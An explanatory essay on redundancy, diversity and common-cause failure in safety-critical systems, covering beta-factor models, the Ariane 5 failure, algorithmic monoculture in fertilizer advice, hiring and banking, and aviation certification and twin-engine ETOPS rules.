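# The cost of redundancy and diversity in safety-critical systems, and what it implies for AI deployment

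## What are redundancy, diversity and correlated failure?

Redundancy means giving a system more components than its task needs, so that the task still gets done when one of them fails. An airliner can stay in the air on fewer engines than it carries. A hospital keeps a backup generator that is idle on most days, and a power grid that meets the N-1 rule keeps working after the loss of any single element. Redundancy works well when components fail for unrelated reasons, but much less well when one cause disables a component and its backup together. Engineers therefore also use diversity, which means making the redundant components different in design so that they are less likely to fail together. ENS's *Diversity*, a glossary entry from the European Nuclear Society, makes the same distinction for reactor safety devices. Redundant devices are several in number, and diverse devices also work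 on physically or technically different principles.

Redundancy and diversity both have a cost, and Hitt and Mulcare (2001), in *Fault-Tolerant Avionics*, consider it "generally not economical" to build a system that tolerates every possible fault. They say designers should choose which faults to cover based on how likely each one is and how much harm it would do. They also report that faults that strike several supposedly separate parts at once have replaced the breakdown of physical parts as the main threat in safety-critical computing.

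Failures are correlated when they occur together more often than they would if they were independent. If A and B are the events that two components have failed, the failures are independent when P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B), and positively correlated when P(A and B) is larger than that. When failures are positively correlated, each component is more likely to have failed if the other has.

*Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, a set of teaching slides by Rausand and Lundteigen of the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, splits the shared cause of these failures into a root cause, which is the basic defect or event, and a coupling factor, which is whatever the components have in common that exposes them all to it. If two pressure sensors read the same pipe through the same tap and solids plug the tap, the plug is the root cause and the shared tap is the coupling factor. With separate taps,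 one sensor would have kept working, even with the same solids in the pipe. Other coupling factors are a shared design, shared software, one installation crew, one maintenance procedure and one location. Analysts at the NRC, the US nuclear regulator, look for similar shared features (mission, manufacturer, maintenance, environment) when they decide which components in a plant might fail together.

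Failures are also correlated in a cascade, where one component's failure causes the next. For example, when a power line breaks, its load can shift to a neighbouring line, which then overheats. A neighbouring line of a different design would overheat too, so the usual remedies are spare capacity and barriers between components rather than diversity.

### Inside one system and across many

People use the word "diversification" for two arrangements that protect different parties.

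One form of redundancy uses several channels within a single system. Each channel is a complete path from sensor to action, and all of them perform the same function so that they can replace or check each other. In a standby arrangement, one channel acts and another takes over if it fails. In a voting arrangement, three channels compute the answer and the system uses the majority result. Two channels can also compare results and raise an alarm when they differ, although the disagreement alone does not show which is wrong. Diversity here means building the channels differently, which benefits whoever depends on that system.

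The other arrangement spans many operators, each of which may run a single system, but a different one from the others, so that one fault does not hit them all. Its opposite is a monoculture, in which all the operators rely on the same design, supplier or model. Suppose that each of 100 hospitals loses its patient records on one day in 1,000. If they all use the same product and every outage comes from a fault in that product, all 100 are down together on one day in 1,000. If they use unrelated products, at least one hospital is down on roughly one day in ten, but all 100 are practically never down together. Either way, the hospitals lose a total of about 36 hospital-days of records a year, and no single hospital is any safer. Using different products only spreads the failures out, which matters if harm grows faster than the number of failures, for instance because patients can go to a neighbouring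 hospital only while its system is still working.

An industry can have one kind of diversity without the other. If every airline bought the same aircraft model, and each aircraft had two dissimilar flight computers, each aircraft would be internally diverse but the industry would be a monoculture.

### The arithmetic of a shared cause

Suppose a safety system has two channels, either of which can do the job alone, and each fails on one in 1,000 demands. A demand is an occasion on which the system has to act. If the channels fail independently, both fail on 0.001 × 0.001 of demands, or one in a million, so doubling the equipment makes the system a thousand times less likely to fail than a single channel.

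Now let 5% of each channel's failures come from causes that also take out the other. This share is the common-cause fraction, which reliability engineers write as β (beta). Rausand and Lundteigen trace the model to K. N. Fleming in 1975 and call it perhaps the most commonly used across industries. It splits a channel's failure rate λ into an independent part and a common part, and defines β as the common part divided by the whole. For two channels that each fail with probability q on a demand, the probability that both fail is then approximately

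((1 − β) × q)² + β × q.

With q = 0.001 and β = 0.05, the first term is about 0.0000009 and the second is 0.00005. The pair fails about once in 20,000 demands, some fifty times as often as it would if the channels failed independently, and the second term accounts for nearly all of that. Adding a second channel reduces the probability of failure by at most a factor of 1/β, which here is 20, however small the first term is.

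A third identical channel barely reduces the probability of system failure in this model. It lowers the independent term to about one in a billion but leaves the common term unchanged, because the model assumes that a common cause disables every channel. Rausand and Lundteigen note that this can be too pessimistic, since in practice a shared cause often disables only some channels. They describe a refinement, the multiple beta-factor model, which adds the probability that a third channel fails given that two already have. One published version of the method sets that probability at 0.5, based on expert judgement. The table applies both models to the example.

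| Arrangement | Failures independent | β = 5%, common cause disables all | β = 5%, refined model |
|---|---|---|---|
| One channel | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Two channels, either is enough | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 20,000 | 1 in 20,000 |
| Three channels, any one is enough | 1 in 1 billion | 1 in 20,000 | 1 in 40,000 |
| Three channels, two must work | 1 in 330,000 | 1 in 19,000 | 1 in 10,000 |

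On the more favorable assumption, a third channel halves the failures, whereas it would cut them by a factor of a thousand if the channels were independent. In the last row, three channels do worse than two because a two-out-of-three vote fails as soon as any two channels fail, and three channels contain three pairs that might share a fault. Designers accept this because the vote also protects against a single channel that acts when it should not, such as a faulty sensor that shuts down a healthy plant. The numerical case for diversity is that lowering β reduces failures more than adding copies does. If the designers of the two-channel system cut β from 5% to 1%, the pair fails about once in 90,000 demands, which is less often than with a third identical channel on either model.

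Engineers estimate β from operating records where they have them, and otherwise from judgement and checklists. IEC 61508, the international standard for safety-related electronic systems, includes a checklist of 37 questions about a design. The answers are converted into a β between 0.5% and 5% for the computers that make the decision, and between 1% and 10% for sensors and for final elements such as valves. The 5% figure is therefore at the top of the range for a computer and near the middle for a valve. Rausand and Lundteigen report complaints that many of the questions are ambiguous, that the scores are not explained, and that an improvement on one or a few questions leaves β unchanged.

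An older checklist, which Humphreys proposed in 1987, grades eight features of a system and gives a β from 30% at worst to about 0.1% at best. Operating procedures carry the most weight, followed by physical separation, and the similarity of the channels carries much less. Improving similarity alone from the worst grade to the best lowers β only from 30% to about 27%. These weights are also expert judgement, but they suggest that two different machines still share many causes of failure if they are in the same room and have the same crew and manual.

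The model also fits diverse channels less well than identical ones, because Fleming's version assumes that all channels have the same failure rate. Rausand and Lundteigen describe a workaround for unlike channels, which uses the geometric mean of their rates, but caution that it can mislead when the rates are far apart. For example, if one channel fails once in 10 demands and the other once in 100,000, the geometric mean is once in 1,000. A β of 5% then predicts a joint failure once in 20,000 demands, which is impossible because the better channel fails only once in 100,000.

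### A backup that failed first

The model also fits software less well, because two copies of a program given the same input do the same thing, while two identical valves wear at different speeds. Ashmore, Hadley and Sharp (2023), in *Reducing the Risk of a Software Common Mode Failure*, conclude that identical copies with identical inputs give no protection against a fault in the software. For these faults, β is close to 100%.

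The standard illustration is the first flight of Ariane 5, a European launcher, on 4 June 1996. The rocket carried two inertial reference units, devices that measure its attitude and movement, with identical hardware and software. One was active, and the other ran as a "hot" standby that the on-board computer was to switch to if the active unit failed. Both units shut down about 37 seconds after the main engine's ignition sequence began. The inquiry report, *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (Lions, 1996), reconstructs what happened.

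Each unit was still running a routine that aligns its sensors before launch and has no purpose after lift-off. More than ten years earlier, engineers had required the routine to keep running on previous Ariane models so that a countdown interrupted in its last seconds could restart without a realignment of 45 minutes or more. This had been useful once, in 1989. Ariane 5 did not need it, but the project kept it for commonality with Ariane 4.

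The routine calculated a value related to horizontal velocity and converted it from a 64-bit number to a 16-bit integer, which cannot hold a value above 32,767. Ariane 5 picked up horizontal speed much faster than Ariane 4, so the value became too large to fit. The conversion raised an error, and the specification required a unit to stop its processor after such an error. The backup stopped first. The active unit hit the same error one data cycle later, within 72 milliseconds, and the on-board computer had no working unit to switch to. It interpreted a diagnostic pattern from the failed unit as flight data and swung the engine nozzles to their limits. The rocket veered, began to break up under the aerodynamic load and self-destructed.

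The rule to stop the processor made sense for the failures its designers had in mind. If a chip fails at random, the unit should shut down and let the other unit take over. Lions attributes the rule to a culture in the Ariane programme of considering only random hardware failures. The telemetry reflected the same assumption. It could send failure details only from the first unit to fail, so the investigators had to recover the other unit from the swamp and savanna around the launch site.

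The engineers also had limited processing time for error protection, because the project had capped the workload of the unit's computer at 80%. They found seven variables that could cause this kind of error, protected four, and left three unprotected because they believed the values were physically limited or had a wide safety margin. They were wrong about one of the three. The partners had also agreed to leave the Ariane 5 trajectory out of the unit's specification, so no test of the unit used it.

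A third identical unit would have stopped too. A unit of different design might have saved the flight if its team had protected the conversion. But a team working from the same specification would still have been required to make the unit halt on error, and would still have lacked the trajectory. Diversity removes only the faults that arise after the designs diverge, and it doesn't always remove those. Ashmore and colleagues cite an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson in which separately written programs shared more faults than would be expected if their faults were independent.

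In its press release on the inquiry, *Ariane 501* (1996), the European Space Agency (ESA) promised to switch off the alignment routine after lift-off, stop the processor from shutting down on a fault, test the units on simulated real trajectories and review how the launcher handles double failures. ESA's *The Inquiry Board's Recommendations* also includes a rule that no sensor may stop sending "best-effort data". These measures address the root cause and the reaction to it, but they don't add a dissimilar second unit, so the coupling factor, the shared software, remains.

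### What the protection costs

The most obvious cost is buying a second engine or data centre, or hiring the second team of programmers that design diversity requires. Spare equipment also adds weight, takes up space and needs staff. It needs regular tests because a standby device can fail unnoticed, and the longer it goes unchecked, the more likely it is to have failed by the time it is needed.

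Diversity may also reduce average performance. An operator who wants an alternative to the best available design often has to accept one that is slower, less accurate or less capable, even during normal operation. Ashmore and colleagues suggest running an older version of a program beside the newest as a cheap way to get some diversity. They would allow this where the new version only improved performance, but not where it fixed a safety problem.

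The cost of added complexity is harder to estimate. Two channels that each fail once in 1,000 demands produce almost twice as many single failures to find and repair as one channel does. The switch or voter that joins them can itself be faulty, and crews who maintain two types of equipment can confuse them. Rausand and Lundteigen report that some sectors avoid diversity for this reason, even though it earns generous credit on the IEC 61508 checklist.

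Finally, diversity can delay improvements. An operator may hold back a better design until a second, different one is ready to run alongside it, or keep an old system in service because it differs from the new one. If the better design is safer, the delay also leads to accidents that it would have prevented.

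## When is a worse but different system worth using, and who would choose it?

An operator who needs one system usually has good reason to pick the most accurate one available. But if every operator picks the same system, they all make its mistakes together, which can do more harm than the same mistakes made separately. Moving some operators to a different, less accurate system makes mistakes more common but spreads them out. The population as a whole gains if spreading out the mistakes prevents more harm than the extra mistakes cause.

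### The threshold

*Algorithmic Monoculture in Machine Learning-based Site-Specific Fertilizer Recommendation* (Belgaid, 2026) derives a condition for when a worse but different system is worth using, from a model of farms that take fertilizer advice from software. Each farm uses one system, which recommends amounts of nitrogen, phosphate and potash. A system's error level, r, is its average squared error. A fraction s of r comes from causes that affect all the system's users, such as a flaw in its training data, and the rest comes from causes specific to each farm.

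The model includes two kinds of harm. Private harm comes from each farm's own wrong recommendation and is proportional to the average error level. Joint harm is the average of all the farms' errors, squared and multiplied by a weight λ (lambda). Private errors go in different directions and nearly cancel out in this average over thousands of farms, but shared errors do not. Because the average is squared, doubling the share of farms that make the same mistake quadruples the joint harm. Joint harm therefore meets the condition from the earlier example of the 100 hospitals, where using different products helped only if harm grew faster than the number of failures.

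Let r1 be the error level of the best system, r2 that of a worse one, and x the share of farms on the worse one. With many farms, and no relation between the two systems' shared errors, the loss per farm is

L(x) = ½ × [(1 − x) × r1 + x × r2] + ½ × λ × s × [(1 − x)² × r1 + x² × r2].

The first term is private harm and the second is joint harm. Suppose that everyone starts on the best system and a small share x moves. Private harm rises by ½ × x × (r2 − r1). Since (1 − x)² is close to 1 − 2x when x is small, joint harm falls by about λ × s × r1 × x. The move pays when the fall is larger than the rise, which means

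λ > (r2 − r1) / (2 × s × r1).

When everyone uses the best system, joint harm is λ × s times as large as private harm. The performance gap, (r2 − r1)/r1, is how much worse the alternative does than the best system when both are working. Moving some users to the alternative is therefore worthwhile once the ratio of joint harm to private harm exceeds half the performance gap. If the alternative is 20% worse, joint harm has to be more than 10% of private harm.

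For example, let r1 = 0.10, r2 = 0.12 and s = 0.25. The threshold is 0.02/0.05, or 0.4. If λ is 2, joint harm under monoculture is half as large as private harm, well above what the condition requires. Setting the slope of L(x) to zero gives the best share for the worse system,

x = [2 × λ × s × r1 − (r2 − r1)] / [2 × λ × s × (r1 + r2)],

which is 0.08/0.22, or about 36%. Average error rises by about 7%, joint harm falls by about 44%, and total loss falls by about 10%. An even split would lower total loss by 8%, while moving everyone to the worse system would raise it by 20%. Even if only joint harm mattered, the worse system's best share would be about 45%.

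### What the alternative has in common with the best system

The example assumes that the two systems' shared errors are unrelated. If the systems tend to go wrong in the same direction, farms that switch still make many of the old mistakes. To account for this, Belgaid's general formula subtracts the covariance of the shared errors from s × r1 in the threshold. Covariance measures how much two quantities vary together, and correlation is the same measure rescaled to run from −1 to 1. The table gives the result for the same two systems with λ at 2.

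| Correlation of shared errors | Covariance | Threshold for λ | Best share for the worse system | Average error | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.40 | 36% | +7.3% | −9.7% |
| 0.25 | 0.007 | 0.55 | 32% | +6.4% | −5.6% |
| 0.50 | 0.014 | 0.88 | 23% | +4.6% | −1.9% |
| 0.73 | 0.020 | 2.00 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

A correlation of 0.5 removes four-fifths of the gain, and a covariance of 0.02 removes all of it. Above a correlation of about 0.91, the worse system is not worth using at any value of λ. The correlation plays much the same role here as the common-cause fraction does for two channels in one machine. Designers can't infer it from two systems having different names or makers, so someone has to measure it, for AI models as for sensors.

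Shared training data is one source of correlated errors. Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026), in *Monoculture Robust Learning*, separate errors caused by chance in training, which can differ between runs, from errors caused by gaps in the data. They describe a rare group of qualified applicants who do not appear in the data. If the group is one person in 1,000, a random sample of 1,000 people misses it about 37% of the time, and every model trained on that sample may then reject the group's members. Training more models on the same sample doesn't help, but a sample of about 4,600 people lowers the chance of missing the group to 1%.

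### The Moroccan calculation

Belgaid applied the model to five Moroccan cereal systems, using published test results for nine kinds of machine-learning model. The dataset covers about 132,000 combinations of crop and location. Belgaid set s at 0.25 and λ at 20, and allowed only mixes that raise average error by at most 10%. The best such mix lowered the modelled loss by 11% to 42%, depending on the crop, with a mean of 19%. For silage maize, the second-best model's error is only 17% higher than the best model's, and the calculation assigns 43% of farms to models other than the best. For irrigated wheat, the second-best model has more than twice the best model's error, and the calculation assigns only 8% of farms to other models.

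These results are modelled, and no farm changed its fertilizer. Belgaid calls the values of s and λ illustrative and says the test results cannot identify s, λ or the correlation between models. The chosen values imply that joint harm under monoculture is five times private harm, so large gains are unsurprising. When Belgaid assumed a correlation of 0.5, the gains fell to between 1% and 16%, and at 0.95 they practically disappeared. An even split among the three best models also lowered the modelled loss, but it raised average error by 23% to 99%.

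Another problem is that the error levels measure how far each model's advice differs from recommendations by Fertimap, an existing Moroccan source of fertilizer advice, not how well crops grew. If Fertimap is wrong about a type of soil, all nine models can learn the mistake, and the tests will score it as correct.

### Why operators choose alike

Even where the condition holds, a single operator has little reason to act on it. In the worked example with λ at 2, the first farm to leave the best system raises its own loss by 0.01 and lowers the joint harm to the whole population by about 0.05, or about five times as much. But if joint harm falls equally on 10,000 farms, that farm's share of the reduction is only about 0.000005, and the loss it added is about 2,000 times larger.

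Belgaid takes the share of farms on each system as given and does not model how farms choose. Economists had already studied this choice for banks, where the problem arises, unexpectedly, from each bank's attempt to be prudent. Wagner (2010), in *Diversification at financial institutions and systemic crises*, finds that diversification, in the sense of one bank spreading its money over many assets, lowers each bank's probability of failure but makes systemic crises more likely. If all banks diversify in the same way, they all hold the same portfolio.

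Two banks and two unrelated assets are enough to show the effect. Suppose each asset is equally likely to end the year at any value between 0 and 100, and a bank fails if its holdings are worth less than 20.

| What the banks hold | A given bank fails | Both banks fail |
|---|---|---|
| Each bank holds a different asset | 20% | 4% |
| 60% in one asset and 40% in the other, with the banks favouring different assets | 8.3% | 6.7% |
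| Both banks hold half of each | 8% | 8% |

A bank that considers only its own safety chooses the even split, which cuts its risk of failure from 20% to 8%. But the two banks then always fail together, which doubles the chance of a double failure. If a double failure costs exactly twice as much as a single one, the even split is still best for everyone. Complete separation is better than the even split only if a double failure costs more than eight times as much as a single one.

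The 60/40 split in the middle row is a better compromise, because it raises each bank's risk by only about 0.3 percentage points and lowers the risk of a double failure by about 1.3 points. A small departure from the even split adds almost no risk for each bank, so it is worthwhile even when a double failure is only slightly worse than two single ones. This fits Wagner's general result that full diversification is no longer desirable once a systemic crisis has costs beyond those of the individual failures. The best degree of diversification may then be "arbitrarily low".

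Beale, Rand, Battey and colleagues (2011) show in *Individual versus systemic risk and the Regulator's Dilemma* that the assets each bank would like to hold differ from the distribution across banks that best supports the system, provided the regulator gives extra weight to avoiding multiple failures. To get that distribution, the regulator has to ask some banks to accept more risk of their own. Wagner (2009) explains in *Efficient Asset Allocations in the Banking Sector and Financial Regulation* why banks will not do this unprompted. A bank's crisis usually harms other banks, and probably harms them more when they are close to failure themselves. The bank's assets determine whether its crisis comes at such a time, but others bear most of the extra harm.

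One remedy is to charge banks for the risk they add to the system. In *A plan for better banking* (2011), a Harvard University release about the regulator's dilemma, Beale recommends "systemic risk capital", funds that banks must hold against this risk. If a bank had to hold more capital when its portfolio resembled everyone else's, it would save money by holding a different one.

The case against similar banks is weaker if one failure can cause another. The simple model leaves out loans between banks. When a bank fails, its lenders lose money and may fail too, even if they hold quite different assets. Making each bank safer then also prevents some of the failures that start a cascade, which is an argument for letting each bank diversify its assets.

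### When the better algorithm makes both firms worse off

These models add joint harm to the harm each operator suffers. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) show in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* that monoculture can lower average results even without this added harm or an unexpected shock.

Their model has two firms that each want to hire one person from the same pool. Each firm ranks the candidates using either its own staff or an algorithm that both firms can use. The algorithm is more accurate than either staff, but it gives both firms the same ranking, whereas the two staffs make independent errors. The firms hire in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked candidate still available.

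If both firms use the algorithm, the one that hires second gets the list's second choice, whereas its own list might have given it its first choice. A firm whose rival uses the algorithm will therefore adopt it only if the algorithm is sufficiently more accurate than the firm's staff. Suppose the algorithm is just accurate enough that such a firm does equally well with the algorithm or its own staff. The firm would do better if both firms relied on their own staff, because a less accurate rival leaves better candidates behind. Both firms are therefore worse off using the algorithm than they were before it existed. If the algorithm is slightly more accurate than this, each firm does better by using it whatever the other does, but both are still worse off than before.

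Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that such an algorithm exists for any level of staff accuracy, under two conditions. First, the second firm must do better when the first firm uses a less accurate ranking. Second, when two equally accurate, independent rankings disagree about the top candidate, the first choice on either list must be better on average than that list's second choice.

A small example uses the Mallows model, one of the ranking models in the paper. Three candidates are worth 2, 1 and 0. Each pair of candidates in the wrong order multiplies a ranking's probability by 0.5 for the staff and by 0.46 for the algorithm. As a result, the staff put the best candidate first 57% of the time and the algorithm 60%. The table gives the average value of the candidate a firm hires.

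| | Rival uses its staff | Rival uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses its staff | 1.241 | 1.229 |
| Firm uses the algorithm | 1.277 | 1.236 |

The firm does better with the algorithm in both columns. But when both firms adopt it, each gets 1.236, compared with 1.241 if neither does. The first hire improves from 1.43 to 1.47, but the second falls from 1.05 to 1.00.

In this example, the loss is about half of one percent, and it occurs only when the algorithm puts the best candidate first between about 59% and 60.5% of the time. Above that range, both firms would be better off with the algorithm than with their staff. Below it, a firm whose rival used the algorithm would keep its own staff. The proof shows that both firms can end up worse off when each chooses the more accurate option, but it doesn't show that this is common or that the loss is large.

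### How large the loss can be

Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2026), in *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture*, prove a limit on the loss for any number of firms and any mixture of shared and private sources of advice. (This is Robert Kleinberg; the two-firm model is Jon Kleinberg's.) The best total the firms could reach is at most twice the total in the worst equilibrium, where no firm can gain by switching alone. This holds if every source is at least as likely to put two candidates in the right order as in the wrong one.

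The proof starts from the people the firms would hire under the best set of choices. In equilibrium, some of them may already have been hired by an earlier firm when the relevant firm's turn comes. If the people taken this way account for at least half of the best total value, the firms in equilibrium already have at least half of it. Otherwise, more than half of that value is still available when the relevant firms hire. Each firm could switch alone to the advice it would use under the best set of choices and, whenever the candidate it would hire under those choices is still available, do at least as well on average. But no firm gains by switching in equilibrium, so together the firms must already have at least half of the best total.

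Kleinberg and colleagues also construct a case that comes close to the limit. A very large pool contains only two candidates of any value, one worth slightly less than the other. One shared source always ranks the best candidate first and the rest at random. A second shared source places both good candidates somewhere near the top, so the firms would hire both if they all used it. But when the others use the first source, each firm does better using it too, and together they almost always hire only one of the two.

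Biased advice raises the limit. If the right order may be only (1 − δ) times as likely as the wrong one, the limit is 1 + 1/(1 − δ)², which is 2 when δ is 0 and 5 when δ is 0.5. If nothing restricts how the advice can be wrong, the loss can grow in proportion to the number of firms.

Kleinberg and colleagues find their main result reassuring, and for hiring it probably is. But the result still allows a loss of half the value, and it applies to a market in which the total is the sum of what each firm gets. Two bad hires are exactly twice as bad as one, so λ is zero. Belgaid's model doesn't limit the loss to a factor of two. Suppose ten systems are almost equally accurate, their shared errors are unrelated across systems, and joint harm under monoculture is five times private harm, as in the Moroccan calculation. Monoculture then produces about four times the loss of an even spread, although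 no single farm gains by leaving the most accurate system.

### Which objections to monoculture hold up

Hedden and Raghavan (2026) argue in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* that monoculture is less harmful than many scholars suppose (Raghavan also co-authored the two-firm model). They most firmly reject the objection about exclusion, the worry that if all employers use the same algorithm, an applicant it rejects will be rejected everywhere. They reply that the number of jobs does not depend on the number of algorithms. If 100 people apply for 90 jobs, ten are left without one whether employers use one algorithm or many. With 90 different algorithms, an applicant can miss out even if every algorithm ranks her second, because each may rank a different person first.

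The reply works because places are limited and a person can take only one. Hedden and Raghavan concede that it does not apply to film awards, where every jury could give its prize to the same actor, and they leave medicine and criminal justice to later work. Medicine seems a hard case for them. If all the clinics in a city use one diagnostic system and it misses a patient's disease, a second opinion won't help that patient, and nobody else gets a correct diagnosis in exchange.

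They also reject objections about agency, meaning people's control over their own prospects, because there are considerations on both sides. Applicants who can afford to send more applications have an advantage under separate algorithms, while a single algorithm gives everyone one target to game.

Objections about information are stronger. In simulations with 1,000 candidates, firms that used independent algorithms hired better people on average than firms that shared one algorithm of the same accuracy. Hedden and Raghavan think perhaps the most compelling objection is that people who share information may explore too little. If the better of two options happens to do badly in its first few trials, people who share all their information may abandon it for good, whereas separate groups each have their own chance to discover that it is better. Hedden and Raghavan prove that, over a long enough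 period, a population that shares its information is more likely than separate groups to misidentify the better option. In practice the problem may be smaller, because large platforms deliberately try uncertain options and some users ignore recommendations.

Hedden and Raghavan's main answer to both information objections is to combine the separate algorithms into an ensemble that everyone shares. In the hiring simulations, a shared algorithm that averaged all the firms' estimates did best of all, slightly ahead of the independent algorithms. Averaging would also do well in Belgaid's model. If every farm in the worked example used the simple average of both systems' advice, and all errors were unrelated, total loss would fall by 45%, compared with 10% when each farm uses only one system. But every farm would then need two systems, and the program that combines them would be a new shared component.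 Hedden and Raghavan acknowledge that collecting the separate information may be too expensive to be practical.

Their critique mostly doesn't affect the argument from joint harm, because they do not consider harm that grows faster than the number of failures. It does weaken the claim that monoculture is bad wherever it occurs. Someone who wants operators to accept a less accurate system has to explain why simultaneous failures do extra harm in that field and show that the alternative fails at different times from the more accurate system. For the two banks, the extra harm would have to come from something like a credit shortage that begins only when both are down.

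## How has aviation decided how many engines, computers and pilots are enough?

Simultaneous failures do far more harm in an airliner than separate ones, because the crew can land elsewhere if one engine stops, but the aircraft comes down if they all do. Regulators have therefore based the redundancy required of each system on the consequences of its failure. They later let airlines fly long routes with fewer engines if there was evidence of reliability.

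### The worse the failure, the rarer it must be

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies new airliner types in the United States. Under section 25.1309 of its regulations, a manufacturer lists the ways each system can fail, classifies each failure by its effects, and shows that the worst failures are the rarest. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), its guidance on how to comply, gives these limits:

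| Class of failure | Effect | Highest average rate per flight hour, roughly |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins or slightly more work for the crew | 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Much smaller safety margins, possibly injuries | 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people | 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Several deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | 1 in a billion |

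A single failure must also not lead to a catastrophic outcome, however unlikely the manufacturer calculates that failure to be. The FAA exempts only failures that any experienced person would agree won't happen. The European rule has the same two requirements, according to the aviation training company Sassofia (2024).

The one-in-a-billion figure dates from the certification of Concorde. In the 1960s, British regulators put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and estimated that a tenth of them came from faults in aircraft systems. They concluded that Concorde's systems should together cause fewer than one severe accident in 10 million hours. Adding up every hazard proved impractical, so they assumed that an aircraft has at most 100 possible catastrophic failures and divided the limit equally among them, which allowed each failure less than once in a billion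 hours.

The tenth was a rough estimate and the 100 was an assumption. Suppose 1,000 aircraft each fly 3,000 hours a year for 30 years, or 90 million hours. A possible failure that just meets the limit has about a 9% chance of happening in that fleet over those years. If the aircraft had 100 such possible failures, the fleet would have about nine catastrophes. The FAA has kept the limit because it considers the safety achieved in service acceptable. It adds that the numbers are not accident targets, and that meeting them is not enough if experience shows that the failure can happen.

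### From the limit to the number of channels

The limits determine how many channels a function needs. Suppose that any one of several channels can perform the function, that each fails independently once in 10,000 hours, and that all of them work at the start of a ten-hour flight. One channel is adequate only if losing the function would be minor. Two channels both fail on one flight in a million, or once in 10 million flight hours, which just meets the limit for a hazardous failure. If the loss would be catastrophic, the aircraft needs three channels, which all fail on the same flight about once in 10 billion flight hours.

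If 1% of channel failures have a common cause that disables every channel, however, two-channel and three-channel systems both fail about once in a million hours. That is a thousand times the rate allowed for a catastrophic failure.

Aircraft often have more channels than such a calculation suggests. The Boeing 777 has three primary flight computers, each with three processors of different makes, and the Airbus A330 has three primary and two secondary flight control computers. Extra channels can expose a wrong command as well as replace a failed computer. Some manufacturers also have separate teams write the software.

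The FAA counts any set of failures as a single failure if the manufacturer cannot show that they are independent. If two computers share a power supply, for example, losing both when it fails is a single failure. Manufacturers use three kinds of analysis to look for such shared causes. Zonal analysis examines equipment installed close together, where a leak or a badly routed cable could damage several systems. Particular risk analysis covers outside events such as fire, lightning and bird strikes. Common mode analysis covers errors in specification, design, manufacture or maintenance that would affect several channels, such as the specification error that made both of Ariane 5's reference units shut down.

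The FAA recommends these studies because independence "may not exist in the practical sense" even where the calculation assumes it. The studies can identify shared causes, but they don't produce a measured common-cause fraction for the calculation. The reliability of the one-in-a-billion figure therefore depends on how well engineers search for links between channels.

Redundancy also fails when a backup is already broken and nobody knows. The FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024) amended section 25.1309 because the earlier rules allowed aircraft in which a hidden fault plus one more failure could be catastrophic. The FAA now wants the chance that the hidden fault is present to be no more than 1 in 1,000. Once it is present, the further failure must occur no more than about once in 100,000 flight hours. A backup that fails once in 100,000 hours would need a check at least every 100 hours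 to meet the first limit. Together the two limits allow one catastrophe in 100 million hours, so the design must still be ten times safer to reach one in a billion hours.

### Two engines across an ocean

US rules long kept twin-engine airliners within 60 minutes of a suitable airport, measured at one-engine speed in still air. The FAA's *Extended Operations (ETOPS) of Multi-Engine Airplanes* (2007) traces the limit to the reliability of engines when the original rules were written. Aircraft with three or four engines had no such limit. In 1977 the FAA began to allow some twins over the Caribbean to fly up to 75 minutes from an airport. In 1985 it raised the maximum to 120 minutes to allow flights from the United States to Europe, and in 1988 it raised it to 180 minutes. The programme became known as ETOPS.

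The approvals replaced some redundancy with proof of reliability. To qualify for flights up to 180 minutes from an airport, each combination of aircraft and engine had to have no more than about 0.02 in-flight shutdowns per 1,000 engine-hours, or one in 50,000 hours. For 120 minutes, the rate could be 0.05 if the manufacturer listed corrections that would bring it down to 0.02. The FAA normally wanted 250,000 engine-hours of experience first. An airline needed a year of experience with the aircraft before it could fly at 120 minutes, and another year at 120 minutes before it could fly at 180.

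The FAA also asked for redundancy in other systems. A twin-engine aircraft needed at least three independent electrical generators, and any auxiliary power unit it relied on had to start after hours in the cold at high altitude. The cargo hold's fire suppression system had to last for the longest permitted diversion plus 15 minutes.

Airlines wanted twins because they are cheaper to run, even though they need more total thrust than four-engine aircraft. An airliner must be able to continue its take-off after an engine fails, which leaves a twin with half its thrust and a four-engine aircraft with three-quarters. If both need about the same thrust to climb, the twin must be built with about twice that amount and the four-engine aircraft with only a third more. Twins save money because they have fewer engines to buy, inspect and overhaul, and because larger engines usually burn less fuel for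 the same thrust. Longer approvals also allow straighter routes. If the 60-minute limit adds half an hour to a seven-hour flight, fuel use rises by about 7%.

The FAA estimated that the 2007 rule itself would add only $20.9 million in costs over 16 years, but most of its requirements for twin-engine planes were already in force as conditions of the earlier approvals.

Airlines accepted the trade on a large scale. According to the FAA, ETOPS flights by twin-engine aircraft rose from fewer than 1,000 a month worldwide in 1985 to more than 1,000 a day in 2004. Airbus stopped making the four-engine A340 in 2011 and delivered its last A380 in 2021. Boeing delivered its last 747 in 2023. Both companies now build only twin-engine airliners.

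### How often would both engines fail?

At 0.02 shutdowns per 1,000 hours, each engine has a 0.00002 chance of stopping in any hour. On a ten-hour flight, the chance that one of the two engines stops is 2 × 10 × 0.00002, or 0.0004. If the nearest airport is three hours away, the chance that the other engine also stops on the way is 3 × 0.00002, or 0.00006. Multiplying these two chances gives 2.4 double failures per 100 million flights.

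That is 2.4 per billion flight hours, slightly above the limit for a catastrophic failure but within the factor of three that the FAA may still accept as "on the order of" one in a billion. The estimate is pessimistic, because most failures would happen closer to an airport.

If 1% of each engine's shutdowns came from a cause that also stops the other engine, the aircraft would lose both engines on 10 × 0.00002 × 0.01 of its flights, or about 2 in a million. That is more than 80 times the rate from independent failures. The table repeats the calculation for other approvals.

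| Time to an airport | Shutdowns per 1,000 engine-hours | Both engines lost, if independent | Both engines lost, with a 1% common-cause fraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 0.02 | 0.8 in 100 million flights | 2.0 in a million flights |
| 2 hours | 0.05 | 10 in 100 million | 5.1 in a million |
| 3 hours | 0.02 | 2.4 in 100 million | 2.0 in a million |
| 3 hours | 0.01 | 0.6 in 100 million | 1.0 in a million |
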